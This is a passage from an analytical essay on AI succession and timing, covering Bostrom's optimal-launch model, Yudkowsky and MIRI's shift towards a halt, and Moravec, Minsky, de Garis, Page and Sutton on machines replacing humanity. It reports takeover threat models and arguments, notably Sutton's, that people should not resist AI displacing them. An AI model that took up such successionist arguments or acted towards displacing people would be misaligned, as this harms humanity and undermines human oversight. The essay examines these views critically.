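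The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence with never launching it, but most people who want to wait want to launch eventually. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence in the end. The models in which people can choose when to launch are therefore more useful.

In the basic timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The starting risk is p₀, and r is the continuous rate at which it falls (0.105 if safety work removes 10 per cent a year). The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The delay that gives the longest average life is

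t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and if the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. Put another way, they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Above that level, the safety gained by waiting a little longer is worth more than the lives lost to ordinary causes, and below it the reverse is true. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
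|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work is very slow, there is often little point in waiting for it, and when it is very fast, people do not need to wait long. Long delays make sense when safety work moves at a speed between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

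The short delays depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom sets the death rate at one in forty every year to get an average of forty remaining years. This gives the right average but puts too many deaths in the early years. At his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about one person in 130 dies each year, because most people now alive are not yet old. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months. If the death rate stayed at its present level, the best delay would be about ten years, by which time the risk would be about 7 per cent. The population would age during those years, so the best delay is somewhat shorter than that, but still years. With this correction, the case for an early launch holds only where the starting risk is low or safety work is very slow.

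Bostrom adds several refinements, including a discount rate for people who care less about distant benefits. They gain less from a life of 1,400 years but have almost as much reason to avoid dying soon, so they wait longer. With a 3 per cent discount rate, a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety work that removes 1 per cent of the risk a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. Another refinement accounts for people who may not value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. Few would bet their lives on a coin toss for the chance to double the time they had left. Accounting for this also lengthens the delay, whereas the prospect of a much better life after the launch shortens it. Bostrom says the basic result still holds after such changes. This seems right when safety work is fairly quick, but less so when it is slow and the starting risk is high.

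His most detailed model has one stage before AGI exists and another after it exists but before it is widely deployed. He expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers get the real system to study, then slow down once they have solved the easier problems. On these assumptions, the best time to pause is near the end, for some months or a few years, and it can even be right to speed up the earlier stage. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

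This advice assumes that someone will be able to pause AI development, and Bostrom doubts how far anyone can. He thinks that technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine when AGI will arrive, and that any lead one company has over its rivals is only a few months. A deliberate pause just before deployment, he says, may be more open to choice. He is therefore much closer to the view that technology follows its own course for the years before AGI than for the months after it. This makes his advice risky, because a competitive race that brings AGI sooner may leave nobody able to pause when it arrives.

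He also worries about government-imposed pauses. A badly designed ban could push research into secret or military programmes. A tightly enforced one could become permanent, or require controls that move the world towards totalitarianism. Ellul had thought that only a worldwide dictatorship could carry out the scientists' plans for remaking humanity, and Bostrom fears that stopping those plans might require something similar. But he doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are, and a comparison would also need to list the dangers of a rushed launch.

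### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculations show a weakness in using transhumanist hopes to guide policy. The hope that technology will bring immensely long and good lives justifies waiting millions of years for a slightly better chance in *Astronomical Waste*, but in the timing paper's simplest model it justifies launching at once with a 96 per cent risk. Somebody who wants to hurry or wait for other reasons can get the preferred answer by choosing which population to count.

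The living also have conflicting interests, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date is earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable. An eighty-year-old may well die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy ten-year-old almost certainly will not. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner. He considers the objection that someone who has reached seventy has had a full life and is owed no more years, and replies that a life now seems complete by that age mainly because old age is so often painful and lonely. This is a fair point about healthy old people, but it does not settle whether they may expose the ten-year-old to a 20 per cent risk of death. A patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, but a launch would risk everyone's. Arendt's political objection applies here, that everyone should decide on changes to everyone's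 conditions.

If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during each year of waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon drop by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait fifty years for AI to become very safe. He does not estimate how likely this is, but a transhumanist who fears AI and wants to live for centuries would have an obvious reason to find out, and to fund the medical research first.

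Readers have taken the timing paper as an argument for going ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", and added that a pause near the very end might make sense but would be risky (Clark, 2026). In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treated the paper as a case for accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He gave his age as 58, which by Bostrom's reckoning gives him more reason than most to want an early launch, but he said that an AI catastrophe might kill him before he reached 65.

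Bostrom has replied that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never claimed to settle the matter. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI debate, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He pointed out that the paper's title limits it to existing people. He also said that governments usually decide on a far narrower basis, since voters give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much more to foreigners. The forum version opens with a note that he had planned a second analysis, from the point of view of all possible future people, but had set it aside and might never do it.

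The first reply is fair, because Bostrom had already said in the 2003 paper that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed. He has mostly expanded on a case that he covered there in a few paragraphs, rather than changed sides. The point about governments is a weaker defence. States do ignore foreigners and future generations, but that does not make it right, and a philosopher who thinks the narrow view may be mistaken has some reason to say what a wider one would recommend.

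A reader also cannot reach a compromise between the two papers just by multiplying each view's numbers by its probability. Suppose she gives a one per cent chance to the view that all possible future lives count. One per cent of 10³⁸ lives is still 10³⁶, vastly more than the eight billion people alive today, so she ends up almost as cautious as someone with no doubts about that view. To give present people substantial weight, she needs a different rule for handling moral uncertainty, such as letting each view control a share of the decision, and neither paper offers one.

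In practice the choice may fall to a few people with interests of their own. Binder warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole, so better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, if a new method cut the danger from 30 per cent to 10, the ageing head of an AI company might launch at once instead of waiting for it to fall to 1 per cent. Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Each new group may then postpone the launch again, until everyone who hoped to benefit has died.

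## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from hastening superintelligence to asking for a halt

Bostrom wants the builders of superintelligence to pause for some months or years before they launch it, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the work now, for as long as it takes to learn how to make such a machine safe. But in 2000, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI (2024) later explained in a strategy update that they had assumed "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". The philosopher Émile Torres, who wants nobody ever to build superintelligence, reports in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky expected his team to succeed in about 2008 or 2010.

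### The founding premise

Yudkowsky's early reasoning was roughly that people had no reason to delay building superintelligence, whether or not anything really is good or bad. If some things are good, a mind far more intelligent than ours would probably discover which, and would act on what it found. If nothing is, a world in which it killed everyone would be no worse than any other.

This is an argument for control successionism, since its conclusion is that the machine should take charge because it will know better than we do. The first half is weak because a mind can know what is right without wanting to do it. A good confidence trickster, for example, understands his victims' feelings very well and robs them anyway. The second half is weak because people have something to lose even if there is no objective value, and parents can object to the death of their children without a theory of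 it.

Yudkowsky gave up the premise slowly. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index of his posts about the change, dates it to between 2000 and 2003. In one of those posts, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes himself in 2001 as fighting a rearguard action against the truth. He gave more and more weight to the possibility that he was wrong but never admitted outright that he was, and he kept finding new justifications for his existing plan. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, which he then called the Friendly AI problem. People often make the story of their own conversion tidier than it was, and Yudkowsky admits in the 2008 post that memory fades. But his writing from the following years supports the view that he kept his enthusiasm for technology after he lost his trust in AI.

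### Intelligence without kindness

Yudkowsky came to believe that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Intelligence here means skill at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose moves that made it more likely to win. A far better chess computer would win more often, but playing better would not make it care whether its opponent enjoyed the game.

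Yudkowsky has also put the idea into fiction. In his story "Three Worlds Collide", which Carlsmith discusses in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, humans meet intelligent aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The aliens have thought about this practice and approve of it, and they kept it even after they became able to change themselves. The story makes it easier to imagine a species that reasons well and has a monstrous morality, though it proves nothing about real minds.

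The book's website, where Yudkowsky and Soares answer readers' questions, lists some arguments against this view in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. Some people say that a mind clever enough to understand pain must care about it. Others say that an AI would value beauty because mathematicians use their sense of beauty to make discoveries, or that it would value fairness because cheats lose trading partners. The fairness argument shows at most that fair dealing is useful to a machine that needs partners, and the machine would have no further reason to be fair once it could do without them.

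The best evidence on the other side is that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, often care about strangers and animals. One commenter on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* listed human peculiarities that might explain this, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict one another. The commenter was not persuaded that kindness depends on such accidents. With only one example, it is hard to say whether kindness is common or rare among intelligent minds.

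Intelligence does not guarantee particular goals, so a brilliant machine could be indifferent to people. Yudkowsky needs two more claims to predict a catastrophe. The first is that engineers cannot yet choose what an AI will care about. They train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve its outputs, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no reason why this should produce a caring mind. The second is that an indifferent superintelligence would harm people. In a 2023 question session, recorded in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interviewer asked why the machine could not fly off into space and leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky replied that it could start colonising the universe slightly earlier if it first used up all the readily accessible energy on the earth's surface.

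Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would spare people if it cared about them even a tiny bit, but said that this was no easier to arrange than full concern, just as somebody must write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally. The comparison assumes that concern for people is complicated and that engineers must build it from nothing. It is weaker if a machine picks up some of that concern from the human writing that companies train it on. Yudkowsky saw faint hope in this training, because such a machine probably understands some things about human values, but he said there was no obvious way to make that understanding control its plans.

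All of this is compatible with wanting a superintelligence very much. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted machines to take over from people because he thought they would be morally better. By 2003 he no longer expected machines to become morally better by themselves, and he became afraid of what he had been trying to build. His fear of AI therefore came from giving up a successionist premise that the classical critics never held.

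### From a child on the tracks to a million years

Four years after the change, Yudkowsky (2007) published *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, a short essay that begins with an unconscious six-year-old girl lying on a railway line. Anyone who could save her should, and anyone who could cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating illness should do so too. Yudkowsky treats these as examples of a general rule that life and health are good and death and sickness are bad. If so, it would also be good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and to restore a slightly sickly 120-year-old to full vigour. Someone who disagrees has to say at what age life stops being good, and why at that age.

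He argues for enhanced intelligence in the same way. If lead or a brain disease would lower a nine-year-old boy's IQ from 120 to 110, somebody should of course protect him. Yudkowsky thinks it would also be good to raise his sister's IQ from 110 to 120 if a treatment could do so without side effects, since otherwise we should be trying to lower the IQ of children who score 120. He sees no point at which this reasoning ends, and he accepts a lifespan of a million years if physics permits one. He defines transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound", and calls it simpler than ordinary humanism because it needs no rule about age.

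The argument is strong against anyone who thinks a healthy person ought to die at eighty or a hundred, because it is very hard to defend a particular age. But life could still change gradually as it gets longer, just as a child becomes an adult without any single day making the difference. Each added century could be worth a little less than the one before, or a person could slowly run out of things worth doing. Yudkowsky can accept the first possibility, because even a small benefit is a benefit. He relies on enhancement to avoid the second. He says people who lived for many centuries would have to expand their minds, eventually beyond the human range, to take in all their experiences.

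That makes the million-year life less like the rescue than it first seems. The girl on the tracks wakes up as the same girl, with the same parents and friends. After a million years of expanding her mind, she might have almost nothing in common with that child, and some philosophers would say the child had not survived. Others would say that a woman of fifty has also changed a great deal since she was six, yet she has not died. Yudkowsky's rule that life is good does not settle which view is right.

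The case of the brother and sister also overlooks that a person can reasonably think it worse to lose an ability than never to gain it. The brother would lose abilities he already uses and may notice the loss, while his sister may be content as she is. This difference explains why someone might feel obliged to protect the boy but merely free to treat the girl, though it does not make the treatment bad for her.

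The rescue also takes almost nothing from other people, whereas if everyone lived for a million years, most of the people who might have been born never would be, as Arendt's remarks about newcomers suggest. Yudkowsky says that his essay deals only with whether a long healthy life is desirable if it is possible. He makes a good case on that limited question, and the limit also explains how he can want a halt to AI, since he can want everyone to live a million years and still reject a machine that would probably kill them first.

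### How much a future can lose

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost all human values but missing one could be worth almost nothing. *Losing the Future*, another page on the book's website, gives the recent example of an AI that acquires the human liking for happiness but not the human dislike of monotony. Such an AI might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, and keep every copy at maximum pleasure forever. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be an incomprehensible tragedy compared with the varied and happy future that could have existed.

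Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten things that people value, and it gets nine perfect scores and a zero. It is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but nothing if its worth is the product. According to the fragility argument, at least some human values work like the product.

The strong version of the argument, that losing a single value would make the future worthless, depends on which value is missing. It is very plausible for consciousness, since a universe in which nobody feels anything is not good for anybody. Bostrom made the same point with his Disneyland without children. It is implausible for music, because a civilisation of loving, curious people with no ear for music would still be worth having. The dislike of monotony is somewhere in between. Someone who believes that only pleasure is good in itself would see the galaxies of tiny happy brains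 as an enormous success. The website's own wording is comparative, and a future can be far worse than another without being worthless.

In the 2023 question session, Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how to get a powerful AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He saw this as the problem, rather than a failure to convey some subtle part of human values. Fragility is therefore not his main reason to expect disaster, and it matters more for deciding what would count as a good successor. Yudkowsky and Soares say they want the people of the distant future to care about one another and to live full lives. They do not much care whether those people have two eyes or five, or whether they are our descendants or our creations.

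### From research to a halt

For about twenty years after the change of mind, MIRI tried to prevent the disaster without stopping AI. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people worried about existential risk. In 2013 it turned to research on the theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it added a more practical programme with a lot of engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put politics first. It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from reckless users. If governments will not do that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

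MIRI had previously thought such an agreement would be so hard to enforce that a technical solution was the better hope. It changed its mind partly because the research had gone badly, and partly because the public and policymakers reacted more sensibly than it had expected after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In its update, MIRI still said that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan looked worse.

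Yudkowsky blames competition between companies, whereas Ellul thought technology follows its own course. In the question session, Yudkowsky said that neither Microsoft nor Google wants to lose to the other. He compared AI to a nuclear weapon made from laundry detergent that spits out gold until somebody makes one too large and it ignites the atmosphere. In his analogy, nobody can calculate how large is too large. Each laboratory in that situation has a reason to make its bomb a little bigger, but a treaty with inspectors could in principle remove that reason.

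### Building it later

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they want humanity to build superintelligence someday, although the book's title could easily suggest otherwise. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they describe themselves as technophiles and ardent fans of most technology, and endorse one day creating minds that surpass humanity. They also think it would be dystopian to lock civilisation into the values of the twenty-first century forever. MIRI's strategy update says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding these hopes from the book's readers. They state them openly on the website, but say there that the topic isn't important for the book's main argument.

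They object to the hurry because they expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone now alive and leave a future without joy. *Losing the Future* describes stars across ten thousand light years, each enclosed in machinery that collects its energy, with nobody happy about it. They suspect that efficient thought doesn't require consciousness, since Deep Blue played chess well without pleasure or pain. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its own consciousness if it got in the way of its goals. Pressed for a number, they guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is well below 50 per cent, and that it is even less likely to care about happy experiences.

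Soares makes the point with a parable. An engineer who values complexity is reassured because he expects the AI's goals to be complex too. The AI burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel, takes apart the stars of young alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching them. The AI never had feelings and has long since had itself dismantled.

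The parable is a good answer to a successionist who hopes that anything sufficiently intelligent will make the future interesting. It does not refute a successionist who first checks that the machines are conscious and kind, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not reject that person's hopes. They call their own values cosmopolitan, meaning that they care about minds very different from ours. They argue that most possible minds would not care about us in return. If people hand all power to a machine that does not value variety, it will use up everything within reach and leave no room for anyone else.

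A definite number would have been more useful than "well below 50 per cent", because the experiential successionist's case depends on it. Someone who put the chance of a happy machine civilisation at 40 per cent might find the gamble attractive if the only alternative were no superintelligence at all. The authors offer a third option, to wait and improve the odds. For anyone who counts future lives as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, even a small improvement would justify a very long wait.

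*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were going to save them, but predicts that it would kill them instead. It argues that the sick have a better chance if humanity backs off, because doctors can go on developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines, with some help from specialised AI systems. This will not help someone with six months to live, but the paper argues that superintelligence won't either. Bostrom's simplest model also favours backing off for anyone who puts the risk above about 97 per cent, even if that person counts only people now alive. Below that level, the answer depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the risk.

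### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect people with ordinary brains to solve alignment. According to a footnote in MIRI's update, both think humanity should first enhance its own intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then let the resulting "(trans)humans" work out how to align an AI. Soares adds that enhancement is far less risky and that regulators could more easily tell whether it had worked.

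In a 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. A genetically enhanced baby born today would still be a child by then. The plan therefore needs a long halt, as several people said in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of an interview with Yudkowsky. One of them, who works on gene editing, thought human genes varied enough to create people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. His calculation gave a predicted IQ of 1,700, but he said it was not clear that anyone could reach that. He expected serious constraints, such as the size of the birth canal, to come first, and thought other traits would probably have to change along with intelligence. Another commenter asked why a person with an IQ of 200 should be able to control a machine at 400, when a person at 80 could not control one at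 200. A third replied that the enhanced researchers would not have to control the machine if they could design it with the right goals.

That reply seems right, but it assumes that the difficulty lies in the researchers' intelligence. One reader of MIRI's update doubted this, estimating that only ten or twenty people had ever tried their own original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed they didn't need it. If alignment researchers are in a similar position, the field may need more people with different ideas rather than greater intelligence. Copied minds would also bring dangers that enhanced children would not, because, as the gene editor pointed out, an enhanced child cannot make a million copies of herself in a few hours.

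Yudkowsky's plan resembles the "Human Engineering" that Anders attacked. Anders objected to altering people so that they could meet the requirements of a machine, and Yudkowsky proposes to alter people because the machine is too hard for them to build safely. An important difference is that the pilot in the centrifuge adapts to a machine whose purpose other people have chosen, while Yudkowsky's enhanced researchers would choose the machine's purpose themselves. Yudkowsky had also wanted to raise the little girl's IQ in 2007, when the only reason he gave was that intelligence is good.

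### The trade he would make

Yudkowsky has twice said in interviews that he does not object to successors as such. The first was a discussion with the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), which has a segment on one species succeeding another. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism, but "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better."

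The second comes from *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of The Trajectory in which Daniel Faggella, who wants humanity to create a worthy successor, interviewed Yudkowsky. Torres is again the source for the wording. Yudkowsky imagined that sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that still cared about each other, were aware of the world and were having fun. In that case, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He also denied that this is "the trade-off we are faced with".

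His conditions rule out every AI project he knows of. Nobody has a reliable way to make a superintelligence care about anything, and he thinks waiting would give humanity a chance of getting such minds without sacrificing anyone. But the remark makes him an experiential successionist in principle, since he would accept a world of happy machines without people if that were the only way to have such machines. In 2000 he was willing to hand the future to a mind better than ours. He apparently still is, and has mainly revised his view of how hard such a mind is to make.

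Yudkowsky described the future he hopes for more fully in the Bankless question session. Asked how humanity might still be alive in a hundred years, he predicted that in such a future somebody would have solved alignment, and that the superintelligences would be "quite nice" to any remaining humans. He said people now alive should be free to choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But he questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children when enhanced ones were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a disabled child. He imagined beings of light having fun in a computer powered by the sun, and suggested that people might clear all the humans off the earth and keep it as a park. He said some of his friends strongly disagree with him about this.

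Torres quotes much of the passage and takes it to mean that the species would be eliminated. Torres leaves out the prediction that superintelligences would be kind to people, and clearing the humans off the earth could mean moving them somewhere else. But Torres is right on the central point, because *Homo sapiens* will eventually disappear if nobody has ordinary children, however kindly the machines treat its last members.

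A commenter on Soares's post might pay five dollars to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but would rather spend the money on satisfying them in a way that led the fish to become higher beings and learn the meaning of friendship. A fish might have preferred to be left alone. Yudkowsky's attitude to ordinary humans is rather like the commenter's attitude to fish. He wants them to flourish, and he thinks that flourishing would turn their descendants into something else.

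The hypothetical trade is also hard to reconcile with the website, where he and Soares call the destruction of humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right and say that killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision is what a supervillain does. The two positions are consistent if a good enough outcome can justify a tragedy, but then the supervillain's mistake is about whether the killing is necessary and whether the plan will work. Someone who thinks that nobody may sacrifice eight billion people without asking them would object even if the killing were necessary and the plan worked.

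## Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton: machines as humanity's heirs

Yudkowsky would accept a world of happy machines without people only if there were no other way to get such machines. By contrast, several prominent AI researchers have expected machines to replace humanity and looked forward to it. Most of them do not consider this a risk. Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Richard Sutton therefore do not belong among the people who warn about AI, even though both groups expect superintelligence and many in both want a posthuman future.

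### Moravec's children of the mind

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known form. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that cultural change would sweep the human race away and that its "own artificial progeny" would take its place, though he did not regard this as oblivion.

Moravec starts from the idea that people inherit genes from their parents, and languages, skills and knowledge from everyone around them. Simpler organisms pass on almost nothing but genes, while humans also depend on a fast-growing culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies, because people have to build and repair the computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argues, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will "find itself out of a job".

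Moravec also complained, as most transhumanists do, that much of what a person works hard to learn dies with them, even though their genes usually survive in relatives. The dying man Anders visited in California, who wanted the doctors to preserve people, might have agreed.

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Moravec called robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more make humanity extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. The comparison holds only if what matters about humanity is its culture. By that standard, humanity would continue in a world of machines that remembered Shakespeare, even if no people were left. Moravec also assumed the machines would turn out well. A 1999 review of his later book *Robot* in *The Futurist* quotes him as calling them children of our minds because they will grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Yudkowsky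 came to see getting machines to share those goals and values as the unsolved problem.

Moravec discussed how people might keep such machines under control in a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, after first estimating when they would arrive. The human retina does roughly a billion computations a second, and he thought a whole brain would need as much power as a million personal computers of the day. Computers had been getting about a thousand times faster every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take about forty. He expected general-purpose robots with the brainpower of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, and robots that could reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. He expected the early robots to cook, clean and weed the lawn, but they did not arrive by 2010.

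The first century of Moravec's future is gentle. Robots do the work, taxes on robot companies fund a pension for everyone, and governments lower the retirement age towards birth. Human voters keep the machines in "disenfranchised bondage", and engineers design the machines to enjoy it. Companies run by AI have the law written into their software and band together against any company that breaks it. People may improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to become a machine of unlimited power must give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on earth, but receives a severance payment to set up a home in space.

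Voters still govern the earth in this scenario, so it is not yet successionism. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser described Moravec's forecast as a new branching in the tree of life, with an empire of inorganic life alongside the organic one. That description fits the 1994 talk better than it fits the book, where Moravec imagines the human race swept away.

The plan is weakest at protecting the earth from beings in space. Moravec expects the economy in space to grow faster than the earth's because it is more competitive and has fewer rules. Its inhabitants can rewrite themselves, and any that fall behind their neighbours will probably be eaten, which he thinks may happen routinely to people who leave the earth late. He counts on law-abiding machines to defend the planet, and on the superintelligences to stay decent because a good reputation is valuable to anyone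 who lives forever. But the superintelligences would lose that reason once they no longer needed anyone on earth as a partner, and by Moravec's own account the defenders would develop more slowly than the beings they were defending against. The retired humans' safety would therefore depend on those beings choosing to leave them alone.

### Minsky's answer and de Garis's war

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in the title of a 1994 *Scientific American* essay whether robots would inherit the earth. He answered that they would, but "they will be our children". Much of the essay is about repairing and extending human beings. Minsky expected people to replace worn-out body parts, then parts of the brain, and finally the whole brain. He called the results "mind children", Moravec's phrase, and suggested that they could think a million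 times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does to us.

On this account the heirs come partly from people who changed themselves gradually, like More's imagined posthuman. Such a being is easier to call a descendant than a factory-built robot is. Minsky moved between the two cases without paying much attention to the difference. It matters a great deal to anyone alive at the time, because a woman who replaces her neurons one at a time may survive as the posthuman, but she is left behind if a company builds a better mind from scratch.

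Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, did consider humanity's replacement by machines a risk. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he forecast that the question of whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, would dominate politics later this century. He called the supporters Cosmists and the opponents Terrans. The Terrans would fear that the machines might exterminate humanity, and would see that they had to act before anyone finished building them. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. De Garis thought the war, fought with the weapons of that time, could kill billions. He admitted to mixed feelings but sided with the Cosmists.

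De Garis accepted a worse trade than the one Yudkowsky said he would take. Yudkowsky's trade required machines he could rely on to be good successors, whereas de Garis thought nobody could be sure how artilects would behave. De Garis was also willing to accept a war that might kill billions before any artilect existed. His position makes sense only if the existence of a godlike mind is enormously valuable in itself, whatever it does and whoever dies for it. He was more open about holding this view than most people who share it.

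### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

The best-known dispute about machine heirs was between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he heard it, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page accused Musk of being a speciesist, someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is made of silicon instead of carbon. Musk has also told the story in interviews. *The New York Times* placed the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places a very similar one at his party in 2013. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports only that Page has called human control of AI speciesist and that he regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs.

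Musk took part in the quarrel, and Tegmark runs an institute that campaigns about AI risk and had received money from Musk. Page does not seem to have given his own version in public, and his position may have been more careful than the one his opponents remember.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) quotes Tegmark's account of Page's view, which includes the forecast that if people let digital minds be free, "the outcome is almost certain to be good". The charge of speciesism doesn't support this forecast. Someone can think that a silicon mind matters as much as a human one and still expect a particular silicon mind to be dangerous, just as we can think all people matter equally and still expect some of them to be dangerous.

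### Sutton's four premises

Sutton offers more of an argument than Page does, and has offered it repeatedly. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In July 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called *AI Succession*. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him as asking why we would want "more intelligent beings kept subservient to us". According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, he also said that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

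He set out his reasoning in order in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

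Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Sutton's first premise is true today, but it doesn't show that a halt is impossible. Hendrycks points out that countries with no common view of how to run the world have still signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those treaties haven't fully worked, and AI may be harder to inspect than a missile silo, so a halt could well fail. Sutton also helps keep the premise true. At a conference in Edmonton, he urged people to prefer "decentralized cooperation" to regulation based on fear, as BetaKit reported in *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He would not need to argue for this if the lack of central control were a fact that people couldn't change.

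The second and third premises are plausible, given enough time. Sutton gives no date, and "eventually" could cover a century in which people learned to make such machines safe. People could also build an intelligent machine without understanding it, as Yudkowsky and Soares say companies are doing now. The third premise could then come true before the second, which would be the dangerous order.

Sutton's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Humans do dominate stronger animals because they are cleverer, but intelligence and power are much less closely linked within human societies, where the best mathematicians do not usually run the country. Sutton has to assume that the gap between AI and people will resemble the gap between people and gorillas, which is a reasonable but uncertain guess about superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, challenged the usual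 fear about this gap in a 2023 discussion with Sutton. According to Rifat's summary in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said history had virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He must have meant deliberate extermination, because people have wiped out many species by hunting them or clearing the land they lived on.

Some forecasts of this kind depend on treating technology as a single thing with a destiny. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, criticises Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for writing a book that turns technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". Moravec is open to a similar criticism, since he extrapolated a trend in computer speed over decades and used it to predict generations of robots. The criticism applies less to Sutton, who thinks nobody can steer because too many people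 and organisations want different things. That reasoning is closer to Yudkowsky's competing laboratories than to Ellul's autonomous technique. According to Rifat, the speakers in the 2023 discussion also agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with calling one outcome inevitable.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that AI will replace humanity, because Sutton's conclusion also covers augmented humans. His prediction would come true if Yudkowsky's enhanced researchers lived for centuries and governed themselves, even if machines replaced no one.

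### From "will" to "should"

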